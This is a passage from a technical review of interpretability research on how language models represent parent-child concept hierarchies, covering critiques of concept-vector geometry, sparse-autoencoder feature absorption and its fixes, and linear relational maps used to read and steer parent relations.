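Park replied under the post that this plot did not include an estimated vector for joy. With both vectors estimated, the cosine between sadness and joy was 0.22. A positive value is reasonable for siblings, since both words name emotions and could follow "a feeling of". But it also suggests that pushing a model away from sadness is a poor way to push it towards joy, which was one of the critics' concerns.

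Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues developed the objection in 2024 and 2025 in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*. They got right angles and simplices even when they replaced Gemma's unembedding vectors with random ones, so these shapes can't depend on anything the model learned. They give two reasons. First, random directions in a space with many dimensions are nearly perpendicular. With 2,048 dimensions, the cosine between two of them has a standard deviation of only 0.02. Second, whitening makes token vectors as perpendicular to each other as possible.

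Simplices are even easier to get. Four vectors form a tetrahedron unless their end points lie in one plane, which is very unlikely in 2,048 dimensions. The tetrahedron is therefore almost no evidence about meaning, though its size may be. A reader of the 2024 post repeated the test with random tokens from Gemma's vocabulary and also got simplices, but their corners were closer to the centre than those for animals. Park replied that the theory also predicts that the words of each category will cluster at its corner. In Gemma, the words cluster this way only roughly.

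### Six tokens and any hierarchy

Golechha and colleagues explain the right angles with a model that has six tokens, a to f, whose vectors have length 1 and are all perpendicular to each other. They call a, b and c "bleggs" and d, e and f "rubes". They then divide the bleggs into a "lant" (a), a "nant" (b) and a "blip" (c). These categories mean nothing, but if each concept vector is the mean of its tokens' vectors, they satisfy the theory perfectly:

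ℓ(blegg) = (a + b + c)/3
ℓ(lant) = a
ℓ(blegg)·ℓ(lant) = 1/3
ℓ(blegg)·ℓ(blegg) = 3 × 1/9 = 1/3

The last two values are equal, so ℓ(blegg) is perpendicular to ℓ(lant) − ℓ(blegg), and the first statement holds. The vector for "nant" also has an inner product of 1/3 with ℓ(blegg), so the second statement holds. The vector for "rube" has an inner product of 0 with both "lant" and "nant", so the third holds. The fourth also holds if we add a top concept that contains all six tokens.

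The original version of the example uses sums of the tokens instead of means, with ℓ(blegg) = a + b + c, which makes the first statement false. The inner product of "blegg" with "lant" is 1, its inner product with itself is 3, and the cosine between ℓ(blegg) and ℓ(lant) − ℓ(blegg) is −0.82. The second and third statements still hold. The error doesn't weaken the objection, because the length prescribed by Park and colleagues' theorem is exactly that of the mean, not the sum.

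The calculation works for any sets of tokens. For sets S and T, where |S| is the number of tokens in S and |S∩T| is the number in both,

ℓ(S)·ℓ(T) = |S∩T| / (|S||T|)

If T is a child of S, all of T's tokens are also in S, so |S∩T| = |T| and the inner product of ℓ(S) and ℓ(T) is 1/|S|. The inner product of ℓ(S) with itself is also 1/|S|, so ℓ(S) is perpendicular to ℓ(T) − ℓ(S). This holds for any nested sets, even arbitrary ones.

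By the same formula, the squared length of ℓ(S) is 1/|S|, so a parent has a shorter vector than its child because it averages over more words. Its cosine with the child is √(|T|/|S|), or 0.71 for a child with half the parent's words. In this example, word counts alone determine which concept looks like the parent. The vector for "blegg" also detects bleggs perfectly, even though "blegg" is only a list of three tokens.

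Gemma has about 125 tokens for every dimension, so its token vectors can't all be perpendicular, and the result holds only approximately. But some of the pattern doesn't require perpendicular tokens. If each of the parent's words belongs to exactly one child and every concept vector is a mean, then the parent's vector is the weighted average of its children's vectors, as with the neuron scores of pooled concepts. The differences between child and parent, weighted in the same way, add up to zero, and so do their inner products with the parent. We should therefore expect cosines scattered around zero from the means of any nested sets, and only a scatter narrower than chance could count as evidence.

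### The controls in the published version

In the reply to the 2024 post, Park agreed that the first version had lacked sufficient baselines. The version published in 2025 has several.

| Token vectors and parents | Cosine with full word lists | Cosine with separate 70% samples |
|---|---|---|
| Real vectors, real parents | near 0 | near 0 |
| Shuffled vectors, real parents | near 0 | about −0.2 |
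| Real vectors, random parents | far from 0 | far from 0 |

With full word lists, the shuffled vectors still give right angles, although the words in each category no longer have related vectors. This confirms the objection, and Park and colleagues give a proof much like the calculation above. They therefore drew a separate 70% sample of words for each synset, so that the child's words were no longer all in the parent's sample. The shuffled vectors then gave a cosine of about −0.2, which is large for 2,048 dimensions, while the real ones stayed near 0. Park and colleagues conclude that the right angles reflect meaning and not just nested sets.

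The value of −0.2 is about what the formula for perpendicular tokens predicts. If a parent has N words and a child has half of them, an average of 49% of the child's words are in both samples. The product of parent and child is still 1/N after sampling, but the product of the parent with itself rises to 1/(0.7N), or 1.43/N, because its sample is smaller. Subtracting the second product from the first gives −0.43/N, and dividing by the lengths gives a cosine of −0.24. For a child with a third of the parent's words, the cosine is −0.19.

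Real vectors avoid this shift if the words of a concept share a large component. The mean of 70% of the words is then close to the mean of all of them, and it hardly matters which words two samples have in common. This control therefore shows that the categories are coherent, much as the test with left-out words does, but adds little about how parents relate to their children.

The control with random parents is even less informative. If a child vector and a random parent vector are perpendicular and equally long, the cosine between the parent and the difference (child minus parent) is −1/√2, or about −0.71, because the parent is subtracted. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) points out that the contrast with real parents then mostly reflects the random vector's nonzero length.

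A more useful control would keep the children intact and combine them under false parents. Suppose a false parent consists of equal numbers of baseball players and rivers, with mean vectors m₁ and m₂. The parent's vector is (m₁ + m₂)/2, and its product with the difference between child and parent is

(‖m₁‖² − ‖m₂‖²)/4

This is zero whenever m₁ and m₂ are equally long, and it would stay near zero with 70% samples, because each child is coherent by itself. The same holds if we replace the rivers with golfers, so we can't tell from the right angle whether baseball players belong with golfers or with rivers. Park and colleagues did not include this control.

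### Similar siblings

The similarity between siblings can show whether their vectors share a component. If athletes share one, the vectors for baseball players and golfers should have a clearly positive cosine, unlike those for baseball players and rivers. Park and colleagues compared the cosines between all their noun concepts with the distances in WordNet and found that concepts close together in the hierarchy had similar vectors. After shuffling, parents and children were still similar because their word lists overlap, but the similarity between siblings disappeared.

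Similarity between concepts is the study's best evidence that the concepts of a taxonomy are connected. The objection about nested lists doesn't apply to it, except where siblings share words. But similarity is symmetric, so it shows that baseball players and golfers are related without showing that "athlete" is the parent of both. The pattern of right angles also doesn't require a special mechanism for hierarchy, because embeddings built only from a model of how often words occur together produce the same pattern, even with separate 70% samples.

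Gangloff (2026), in *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure*, tested for hierarchy using mathematical structures such as groups and rings instead of nested lists of examples. The definitions of these structures determine which structures include which. A language model wrote separate texts about each structure, and the concept vectors came from the hidden states of other models at the end of each text. With Park and colleagues' estimator, parent vectors were not perpendicular to the difference between child and parent vectors.

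With ordinary mean vectors, texts about a structure scored higher on concepts closer to it in the graph of definitions. But the vectors correctly identified the broader of two concepts in 54 to 59% of cases, which was not significantly better than chance. This result doesn't contradict the findings on Gemma's vocabulary, because Gangloff studied whole texts and hidden layers. But it suggests that the right angles depend heavily on using the same examples for parent and child concepts.

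### One layer and one token

The theory relies on softmax linking context vectors directly to unembedding vectors, which happens only after the last layer. In the middle of a model, a hidden state must still pass through more layers, and whitening the vocabulary does not establish how to measure angles there. Park and colleagues describe the geometry of the inner layers as an important open question. In their 2026 survey, Lee and colleagues warn against using such results to justify claims about the inner layers.

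In the last layer, the main tests examine the model's vocabulary, not its response to text. They suggest that "golfer" and "pitcher" have related unembedding vectors, but they don't show that the context vector moves towards "athlete" when the model reads about Babe Ruth. "Pitcher" also has the same unembedding vector whether it means a baseball player or a jug, and WordNet lists it under both.

The restriction to single tokens excludes most names, including Babe Ruth's, and many ordinary terms. *Frame Representation Hypothesis* (Valois, Souza and colleagues, 2024) reports that for most models, less than 1% of the entries in the Open Multilingual WordNet, which covers many languages, are single tokens. The proportion is presumably higher for English alone, but the requirement of 50 words still limits the test to fairly broad concepts with short names. The 593 noun synsets are little more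 than 1% of the 48,800 that WordNet had in 1993.

Averaging the token vectors of a longer word would lose the order of the tokens. In an example from Valois and colleagues, Gemma 2 splits "admit" into "ad" and "mit", and the Spanish word "mitad" (half) into "mit" and "ad", so the two words would have the same average. They propose representing a word as an ordered sequence of token vectors, which they call a frame, and a concept as the centre of its words' frames. This extends the method to more than 100,000 concepts, but it still uses unembedding vectors, which do not depend on the surrounding text.

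Park and colleagues also conclude that sparse autoencoders might have trouble separating the vectors for "animal", "mammal" and "bird", because these would be so similar. They suggest looking instead for one vector for "animal" and others for what mammals and birds add to it. This advice requires only that related concepts share a large component, and the evidence for that is better than the evidence for exact right angles.

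## Parent and child concepts in sparse autoencoders, 2023 to 2026

Sparse autoencoders have trouble with nested concepts, as Park and colleagues expected, partly because parent and child concepts have similar vectors. Training also favours descriptions that use few concepts, and a description that includes "dog" can easily omit "animal".

### A dictionary in place of neurons

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that learns to rebuild a model's hidden states from a few vectors at a time. Slightly simplified from Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, it computes

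z = ReLU(Eh + b)
ĥ = Dz + c

Here h is the hidden state, ĥ is the reconstruction, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each entry of z is the activation of one latent. The first line, the encoder, determines which latents are active. The second line, the decoder, multiplies each latent's vector (a column of D) by its activation and adds up the results. A latent therefore has two parts, a detector in the encoder and a concept vector in the decoder. Training minimises

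‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ zᵢ

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalizes every activation, so that only a few latents are active on any one token. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) notes that the decoder vectors have length 1 by convention. Without this constraint, an SAE could avoid the penalty by combining long decoder vectors with tiny activations. TopK SAEs, a later design, drop the penalty and keep only the k largest activations.

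Researchers hoped that latents would correspond to single concepts more often than neurons do. A model can encode more concepts than it has coordinates by giving them directions that overlap slightly, which is one explanation for why some neurons respond to several unrelated things. An SAE has far more latents than the hidden state has coordinates, so each concept could have its own latent, and training requires no labels. At the name "Ruth", an ideal SAE would activate separate latents for person, athlete and baseball player, and the "athlete" latent would also activate on golfers. But the second term of the loss penalizes all three activations at "Ruth".

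### Splitting and absorption

In 2023 Bricken and colleagues described feature splitting, in which one latent in a small dictionary becomes several narrower ones in a larger dictionary. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a punctuation latent that splits into latents for full stops, commas and question marks. The larger dictionary then has no general punctuation latent, and the direction for punctuation remains only as a component of the narrower latents' vectors. The paper also cites a finding by Leask and colleagues that when a dictionary doubled in size, only a third of the latents in the larger one represented new concepts.

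In feature absorption, the latent for a broad concept remains but stops responding to some members of that concept. This can lower the SAE's sparsity penalty. Suppose "animal" and "dog" are two vectors of length 1 at right angles, and the hidden state for a dog is their sum. An SAE can reconstruct this sum with two latents, each with an activation of 1, for a penalty of 2. It can also use a single latent that points along the sum, which has length √2, so the activation and the penalty are only 1.41. The table also shows a solution halfway between these two.

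| | "Animal" on other animals | "Animal" on dogs | "Dog" on dogs | Total cost on dogs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No absorption | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Half absorption | 1 | 0.5 | 1.12 | 1.62 |
| Full absorption | 1 | 0 | 1.41 | 1.41 |

All three solutions reconstruct the hidden state perfectly and differ only in their sparsity penalty, which falls steadily as the "animal" latent's activation on dogs drops to zero. Chanin and colleagues prove the same for decoder vectors of any length, where the penalty falls from 2 to 1. TopK SAEs have no sparsity penalty, but absorption still helps them because it frees one of the k slots for another latent.

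If every kind of animal gets its own latent, the "animal" latent is never active, and absorption has become complete splitting. When only some kinds have their own latents, the dictionary contains a latent that appears to represent "animal" in most texts but fails to activate on those kinds.

The gaps are only in the encoder's detection of "animal". The decoder vector for "animal" can still be correct, and the "dog" latent's decoder vector now contains "animal" too. Apart from its length, the "dog" vector matches Park and colleagues' vector for a child concept, which is the parent's vector plus a component at right angles to it. The decoder vectors of two absorbing latents, one for dogs and one for cats, would have a cosine of 0.5 even if "animal" were all they shared. The decoder may therefore preserve a parent concept that is missing from the activations. Chanin and colleagues suggest using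 the mismatch between encoder and decoder to recover hierarchies.

They also produced absorption in an artificial dataset with four perpendicular features. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. When one feature (the child) occurred only together with another (the parent), the parent's latent stayed inactive whenever the child was present. The effect was smaller when the link was weaker. If the child occurred without its parent 5% of the time, the parent's latent still activated when both were present, but at 0.67 instead of 1.

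### Absorption in real models

To measure absorption in a language model, Chanin and colleagues needed a parent concept with undisputed members, so they used the first letter of a word. "Starts with S" is a parent of "the word *short*" because every occurrence of *short* starts with S. They asked Gemma 2 2B for the first letters of words and measured absorption in four steps.

1. They trained an ordinary linear probe for each letter.
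2. They found the latents that detect the letter, using sparse probes. An extra latent counted if it raised the F1 score by more than 0.03.
3. They collected the words that the linear probe classified correctly although all of these latents were silent.
4. For these words, they estimated how much removing each active latent would lower the model's score for the correct letter. They counted a word as absorbed if one latent's effect exceeded every other's by at least 1.0, and if that latent's vector had a cosine above 0.025 with the probe.

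The absorption rate is the number of absorbed words divided by the number of words the probe classified correctly.

In one SAE, latent 6510 detected words starting with S with an F1 of 0.81 but did not activate on "short". Latent 1085, which responds to variants of the word "short", activated instead. Its vector had a cosine of 0.12 with the probe for S, about a fifth of latent 6510's, but its activation was about five times as high, so it contributed about as much of the "S" direction as latent 6510 does when active. Removing latent 1085 strongly reduced the model's score for the correct letter, but had no significant effect once the researchers had deleted the "S" component from its vector. The model was therefore using the parent concept "starts with S" for "short", and monitoring only latent 6510 would have missed this.

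Absorption occurred in every SAE they tested, including hundreds that other researchers had published, and was more common in larger dictionaries and in those with fewer active latents. Bussmann and colleagues later reported a rate of 0.49 for a standard SAE with 65,536 latents and an average of 40 active. The measure probably underestimates the problem, since it doesn't count latents that are only weakened or cases where several latents share the absorbed direction. It also can't be used after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, because by then attention has copied the letter to the position where the model answers.

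First letters are an odd kind of hierarchy, and the rate for semantic parents such as "athlete" could be quite different. But there is at least one semantic example, which Bussmann and colleagues found in a small model trained on children's stories. Their dictionary of 300 latents had one for female words, including "she", "girl" and names such as Lily and Sue. In their dictionary of 1,000, the matching latent no longer responded to "Lily", which had its own latent. An "athlete" latent that does not activate on "Ruth" is therefore poor evidence that the model fails to represent Ruth as an athlete.

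### Matryoshka dictionaries

Bussmann and colleagues changed the loss so that silencing a parent has a price. Their Matryoshka SAE, named after the Russian nesting dolls, puts the latents in a fixed order and divides them into nested groups. The first 2,048 latents have to rebuild the hidden state by themselves, then the first 6,144, and so on up to all 65,536. Leaving out a small extra term, the loss is

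Σₘ ‖h − ĥₘ‖²

where ĥₘ is the reconstruction from the first m latents.

Suppose the first group contains "animal" but not "dog". If "animal" is active on a dog, the first reconstruction lacks only the "dog" part, and its squared error is 1. If "animal" is inactive, the error is 2. This extra error now counts against the advantage of using fewer latents.

In Gemma 2 2B, with an average of 40 active latents, the absorption rate fell from 0.49 to 0.05. A standard SAE needed about three latents to detect each first letter, while the Matryoshka SAE needed one. The Matryoshka SAE's reconstruction was slightly worse, explaining 70% of the variance in the hidden states instead of 72%, and training took about 50% longer. When the researchers gave larger groups more weight in the loss, the language model worked better with the reconstructed states, but absorption increased again. This suggests a trade-off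 between reconstructing the hidden states accurately and keeping parent latents intact.

The order of the latents doesn't show which child belongs to which parent. It also reflects how much each latent helps with reconstruction, so a frequent narrow concept could come before a rare broad one. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) notes that the method also does not guarantee the same latents from one training run to the next. If "athlete" appeared in one run and not in another, its place in the first group would be weak evidence about the language model.

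### Parents with their own small dictionaries

Muchane, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures*, a group that includes Park, built parent and child into the network. Each top-level latent has its own small SAE, which runs only when that latent is active:

ĥ = Σⱼ (zⱼdⱼ + UⱼSⱼ(Vⱼh))

The sum runs over the active top-level latents, and zⱼdⱼ is each latent's activation times its vector. The matrix Vⱼ reduces the hidden state to four or eight numbers, Sⱼ is an SAE with 16 or 64 child latents, and Uⱼ turns the output of Sⱼ back into a full-sized vector. Only one child per parent can be active. An extra loss term penalises the error of the top level alone, so that parents have to be useful without their children.

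On layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B, this design reconstructed hidden states better than a standard SAE with the same number of top-level latents, with little extra computation. Absorption of first letters also grew more slowly with dictionary size. The new design had fewer separate latents for the same thing in different languages. When the researchers compared the eight most active latents at the end of English and French versions of the same sentences, an average of 8.4 out of a possible 16 latents differed, compared with 9.8 for the standard SAE.

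The design here prevents a child latent from being active without its parent, so this structure, like that of the label vectors of Shimaoka and colleagues, is not evidence that the language model has the same structure. The evidence that the children are meaningful consists mainly of examples, and these are mixed. "Midwestern states" is a proper subclass of its parent, "US states". But a latent for airports has children for US airports, the word "airport" and the size of airports, and a "Bay Area" latent has a child for Stanford, which is a place in the Bay Area rather than a kind of Bay Area.

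The design also has only two levels, while Ruth's path has three ("person", "athlete", "baseball player"). If "athlete" is a top-level latent and "baseball player" is its child, "person" has to be another top-level latent, and nothing in the architecture prevents "athlete" from absorbing "person".

### Matching pursuit

A standard encoder computes all activations at once. Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *From Flat to Hierarchical*, replaced it with matching pursuit, an older algorithm that selects latents one at a time. The algorithm finds the dictionary vector with the largest inner product with the hidden state, subtracts that vector's contribution, and repeats on the remainder. The remainder is perpendicular to the vector just removed. If the algorithm removes "animal" first, the next latent has to capture what "animal" left out, such as the difference between dogs and other animals.

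The researchers tested this on artificial data with 11 parent concepts, three of which had three children each. Two standard SAEs absorbed the parents. A Matryoshka SAE kept parents and children apart but gave siblings vectors that pointed partly away from each other, unlike those in the original data. Matching pursuit recovered both the parent-child structure and the similarity between siblings, but it failed when concepts on the same level were too similar.

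Absorption can still occur with the greedy search. If the dictionary contains a vector along the sum of "animal" and "dog", that vector has an inner product of 1.41 with a dog's hidden state, while "animal" alone has an inner product of 1. The algorithm would choose the sum first, leaving no residual. Its success on the artificial data therefore depends on which vectors it learns, and may not carry over to language models. The main tests on real models used image models and models that link images with text. In those tests, the method explained more of the variance with the same number of active latents, and adding latents never made the reconstruction worse.

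Costa and colleagues don't claim that their design is better in general. It assumes that concepts at different levels are represented at right angles, which may be wrong for some data, and its greedy search can miss the best combination of latents. Because the design takes this assumption from Park and colleagues, right angles between the latents it selects aren't independent evidence for Park and colleagues' theory.

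### Criteria for a hierarchy of latents

These designs came with different tests, which made it hard to compare them. Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, proposed a common set. Most directly related to absorption is activation implication, the share of inputs with an active child on which the parent is active too:

P(parent active | child active)

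Full absorption makes this measure 0. But a latent that is active on every input would score 1 as the parent of anything, so the measure should be used with others. One checks that a parent's children resemble each other, and another checks that the parent's activation rises with that of its strongest child. The second detects a soft form of absorption, in which the parent stays active but weakens as the child gets stronger, as in the middle row of the table for dogs.

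The researchers applied the tests to SAEs trained on visual data, including some designed to produce hierarchies. The latents were a reasonable basis for hierarchies, but both forms of absorption systematically damaged them. Whether the same holds for text is an open question. The criteria also allow relations other than is-a. Grandien and colleagues accept "tennis racket" as a child of "tennis", so an SAE could pass every test with a hierarchy of topics, like the one in BERT ConceptNet.

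### Latents compared with plain probes

If latents correspond to the concepts a model uses, a classifier built on a few of them should need less data and generalise better than one built on the raw hidden state. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this on 113 yes-or-no tasks with Gemma 2 9B and repeated the main experiments with Llama 3.1 8B. One task was to decide whether an athlete plays basketball, with Jimmy Butler as a positive example and the baseball player Steve Balboni as a negative one.

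For each task, the researchers picked the 16 or 128 latents whose average activation differed most between the two classes, much as Probeless picks neurons, and trained a linear classifier on them. The competing methods used the hidden state directly. To imitate how a practitioner would choose a method, the researchers selected the best one for each task on validation data and measured its AUC on separate test data. They did this once with the SAE classifiers among the options and once without.

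With plenty of balanced data, an SAE classifier was the best option on the validation data in 14 of the 113 tasks, but adding SAE classifiers to the options slightly lowered the average test result. They also gave no overall improvement when data was scarce, classes were imbalanced or labels were wrong. In eight tasks where the test data differed from the training data, SAE classifiers often did worse than an ordinary probe. For example, a latent for the phrase "living room" had an AUC of 0.99 in the original task but 0.64 after the researchers translated the texts, and it did not activate on the French phrase.

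Better SAEs might change this, but across eight designs, including Matryoshka SAEs, newer ones were only slightly better, and the trend was not statistically significant. Bussmann and colleagues had found that their Matryoshka SAE did better than standard ones in similar tasks, but they compared it with other SAEs, not with plain probes. Kantamneni and colleagues also discuss a more favourable result by Gallifant and colleagues, who used every latent and combined activations from all tokens, but whose plain probes used only one token. When Kantamneni and colleagues combined tokens in a similar way, SAE classifiers beat single-token probes on 19.6% of datasets, but this fell to 8.7% when the plain probes could also combine tokens.

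*Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026) reports a similar result in physics. A linear probe predicted a type of measurement error with an AUC of 0.925, but no single latent passed the study's tests for the same property. This difference is expected because a probe is trained on the labels and can combine all coordinates. A model of neutrino data may also differ from a language model in many ways.

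SAEs did have one advantage, on mislabeled data. In a dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences with many wrong labels, a single latent matched the corrected labels on the mislabeled examples more often than a probe trained on the original labels did. Latents are learned without labels, so labeling errors can't affect what they represent. SAEs could therefore be useful when entity labels are copied from a knowledge base and may be wrong.

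A plain probe is the safer detector for a parent concept with good labels. A 16-latent SAE classifier for athletes could be detecting 16 individual sports rather than a general athlete concept. The latents' decoder vectors would be more informative, because absorption should leave a common "athlete" component in them.

### Latents for the relation itself

SAEs can also help to look for the is-a relation between two words. In *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?*, Diera and Scherp trained probes to classify WordNet word pairs by their relation. They used 1,000 pairs for each of four relations and 1,000 random pairs, put them in neutral sentences such as "Consider A and B together", and kept the test words out of training. They then ranked an SAE's latents by their weight in a probe and changed the top 256 in Llama 3.1 8B, less than 1% of the dictionary. In one experiment they added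 a relation's latents to random pairs, and in the other they removed those latents from pairs with that relation.

| Llama 3.1 8B | Hypernymy | Hyponymy | Antonymy | Synonymy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe accuracy on hidden states, best layer | 0.75 | 0.84 | 0.98 | 0.74 |
| Net share of random pairs that switched to the relation | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| Share of pairs that lost the correct label after removal | 0.35 | 0.41 | 0.62 | 0.24 |

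Changing randomly chosen latents had less than a tenth of the effect. In GPT-2 and Pythia 70M, even the selected latents had much weaker effects.

Diera and Scherp conclude that the model encodes hypernymy redundantly, so that it survives the loss of some latents, while hyponymy depends on a compact set. The share of pairs that lost their label differed little between the two relations, at 35% against 41%. But removing latents lowered the probe's margin in favour of the correct relation by 0.94 standardised units for hyponymy and only 0.18 for hypernymy. Since so many hypernym pairs still lost their label, many of them probably had small margins before the removal.

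These interventions changed the probe's answer, and the researchers make no claim about the model's output. They chose the latents for their large weights in the probe, so a large effect on the probe is partly a result of that choice.

It is also unclear whether the 256 latents encode a relation. Like the classifiers that Levy and colleagues examined, the probe may rely on how general the second word is, perhaps along with a sign that the two words are related. Keeping test words out of training prevents the probe from memorising that "animal" is a general word, but it could still infer a word's generality from that word's hidden state. Testing pairs such as "dog, vehicle" and "dog, veterinarian" would help check this.

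### Spillover between related concepts

An SAE dictionary lists concepts as separate entries, but changing one concept in a model can change others. In *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models*, Kozlowski and Boutyline (2026) measured this without using an SAE, on 32 scales between opposites such as soft and hard or beautiful and ugly. For each scale, they averaged the differences between the hidden states of ten pairs of antonyms to get a vector. They then projected 360 words onto these vectors and compared the results with ratings from a survey of 1,750 people. In two Llama models, the correlations ranged from just over 0.3 to more than 0.8, depending on the scale.

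The vectors were far from independent. Three dimensions accounted for more than 45% of the variation among the 32 vectors in the 3-billion-parameter model and more than 33% in the 70-billion-parameter one. If the scales had been unrelated, each vector would have accounted for about 3%. The cosine between two scales also predicted how closely people's ratings on the two scales agreed. *Beyond a Bag of Features* reports that the overlap between concepts' sets of active latents matched human conceptual structure less closely than cosine similarity did.

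Kozlowski and Boutyline then pushed a word's hidden states along one scale and asked the model to rate the word on another. The ratings changed more when the cosine between the two scales was higher. For example, pushing "piano" towards "beautiful" should also make the model more likely to rate it as soft. Unlike the changes to the WordNet probes, this effect appeared in the model's answers.

The study did not include parent and child concepts, but its finding makes them harder to test for by intervention. If pushing a name towards "baseball player" also makes a model more likely to call the person an athlete, this may be only because the two vectors are similar. If so, pushing towards "athlete" should make the model more likely to call the person a baseball player by about as much, whereas an is-a relation holds only from child to parent.

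## Reading and editing parent relations in the hidden layers, 2024 to 2026

Researchers have looked for a simple function that turns a child's hidden state into its parent's, such as "Tokyo" into "Japan", because a function has a direction, from input to output, which similarity between vectors lacks. They have also run the function in reverse to edit the model's answers.

### A linear map for a relation

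Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, derived such functions from the model instead of training a probe. In the prompt "Tokyo is part of", let s be the hidden state at "Tokyo" in a middle layer, and o the final hidden state, from which the model predicts "Japan". The layers in between compute o from s, so o = F(s). Multiplying a small change in s by a matrix called the Jacobian of F gives approximately the resulting change in o. The Jacobian records how much each coordinate of o changes when a coordinate of s changes slightly.

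In one dimension, the Jacobian is the slope of a curve. If F(s) = s², the slope at s = 3 is 6, and the line 6s − 9 touches the curve there. At s = 4 the line gives 15 instead of 16, but at s = 10 it gives 51 instead of 100. The researchers calculated the Jacobian J for eight subjects of the same relation and averaged the results:

W = average of J
b = average of F(s) − Js
R(s) = Ws + b

If R also works for new subjects, the model computes this relation almost linearly. The researchers call R a linear relational embedding.

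The tests covered 47 relations, mainly in GPT-J, an open model. For 48% of the relations, the linear map R predicted the same first token as the full model for most subjects. Other relations had no such map. GPT-J could name the chief executives of 69 companies, but no linear method matched its answers more than 6% of the time. Failure to find a linear map is therefore weak evidence that a model hasn't learned a relation.

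The maps could also recover facts that the model did not output. For example, when a prompt stated twice that the capital of England is Oslo, GPT-J usually repeated the error. On thousands of such prompts, the model's top prediction was the true answer in 2% of cases, while a map applied to the subject's hidden state gave the true answer in 54%.

It is less clear that each map represents a particular relation. In *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models*, Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues (2025) applied each map to the subjects of all the other relations and found that the maps extract broad properties. For example, the map from capital cities to their countries and the map from foods to their countries both extract an associated country. A map that takes "Tokyo" to "Japan" might therefore also take "sushi" to "Japan", although sushi is not a part of Japan.

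### Running the map backwards

In *Identifying Linear Relational Concepts in Large Language Models*, Chanin, Hunter and Camburu (2023) used the inverse of the map W to find concept vectors. W maps cities to countries, so its inverse turns the hidden state for "Japan" into a direction in the space of cities. Hidden states of Japanese cities should have a large inner product with this direction.

An exact inverse of W works badly. Suppose W doubles the first coordinate of a hidden state and multiplies the second by 0.01. If the hidden states for two countries differ by (4, 0.1), the exact inverse turns this difference into (2, 10). The second coordinate dominates, although it has almost no influence on the country. A low-rank pseudo-inverse, written W†, keeps only the directions that W stretches most and gives (2, 0). In Llama-2 7B, whose hidden states have 4,096 coordinates, the method worked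 best with about 200 directions.

Chanin and colleagues also averaged over all the tokens of the object and took its hidden state from before the last layer, which let them include concepts with longer names, such as "South Africa". In Llama-2 7B, the vectors identified the object with an accuracy of 0.81, compared with 0.73 for a linear support vector machine (SVM), a classifier that separates classes by the widest possible margin. Edits with the vectors made the intended answer more probable than the original one in 78% of cases, compared with 69% for the SVM. In GPT-J, the vectors' advantage over the SVM was statistically significant for edits but not for accuracy.

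Reading accuracy rose up to layer 19 of Llama-2's 32, but vectors from earlier layers steered the model better. The researchers suggest that the early layers haven't yet added the relevant facts to the subject's hidden state.

They also warn that a correct answer can be a guess. GPT-J names Clint Eastwood as the father of almost any invented person called Eastwood, so filtering for correct answers doesn't ensure that the model has stored the fact.

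### Linear hierarchical encoding

Sakata and colleagues applied this method to whole taxonomies and called the result linear hierarchical encoding (LHE). They fitted a separate map for each step of each taxonomy, such as cities to countries or countries to regions. For the step from Tokyo to Japan in Llama 3.1 8B, the method works as follows.

1. Take the hidden state s at the last token of a city's name in layer 12, and the average hidden state o over the tokens of its country's name in layer 21.
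2. Average the Jacobians and constants over eight training pairs to get W and b.
3. Compute W†(o − b) for examples whose parent is Japan, average the results and scale the average to length 1. This gives the concept vector v(Japan).
4. To read Tokyo's parent, choose the country c for which v(c) has the largest inner product with Tokyo's hidden state.
5. To change the parent to France, edit the hidden state h at the last token of "Tokyo" in every layer:

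h ← h + β‖h‖(v(France) − v(Japan))

The edit's strength, β, was 0.085 for this model. If the two concept vectors are perpendicular, the edit is about 12% as long as the hidden state. The edit succeeds if the model then gives "France" a higher probability than "Japan". For names with several tokens, the researchers compared the probability of each name's least likely token.

The researchers tested four models on taxonomies of locations, persons, organizations, organisms and research topics. The location steps, such as Tokyo to Japan, are part-of relations rather than kind-of relations. In the taxonomy of persons, they tested the steps from Ruth to baseball player and from baseball player to athlete, but not from athlete to person, because "person" is the only concept at the top. The models had to choose the parent from a list of options, and the researchers kept only the cases that a model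 answered correctly.

They also kept whole branches of each taxonomy out of training. For locations, they fitted the maps on Europe, the Americas and Oceania, and tested them on Asia and Africa. A map that takes Tokyo to Japan was therefore fitted only on pairs such as Paris and France. This is good evidence that one rule connects cities and countries in different parts of the world. However, the concept vector for Japan still comes from correctly labelled pairs that include Japan, so the test differs from training an "athlete" probe without golfers and checking whether it recognises golfers.

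The table gives the averages over the five domains for Llama 3.1 8B. Input averaging uses the mean hidden state of a parent's children as the concept vector.

| | LHE | SVM | Input averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.40 |
| Steering success | 0.56 | 0.35 | 0.16 |

LHE had the highest accuracy in all 20 combinations of the four models and five domains, and the highest steering success in 18. An SVM can't predict labels missing from its training data, so Sakata and colleagues gave it part of the test data. They describe this as an advantage for the SVM, but LHE also needed labelled pairs for the new parents, so the advantage may be small. A two-layer neural network trained to predict the parent's hidden state had an accuracy of only 0.34, so a more flexible decoder did not help here.

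Steering success is a lenient measure, because the new parent only has to score higher than the old one. In a separate set of edits to Llama 3.1 8B, the intended parent was the model's top answer in 31% of cases, up from 1% before the edit.

### Shuffled parents and random directions

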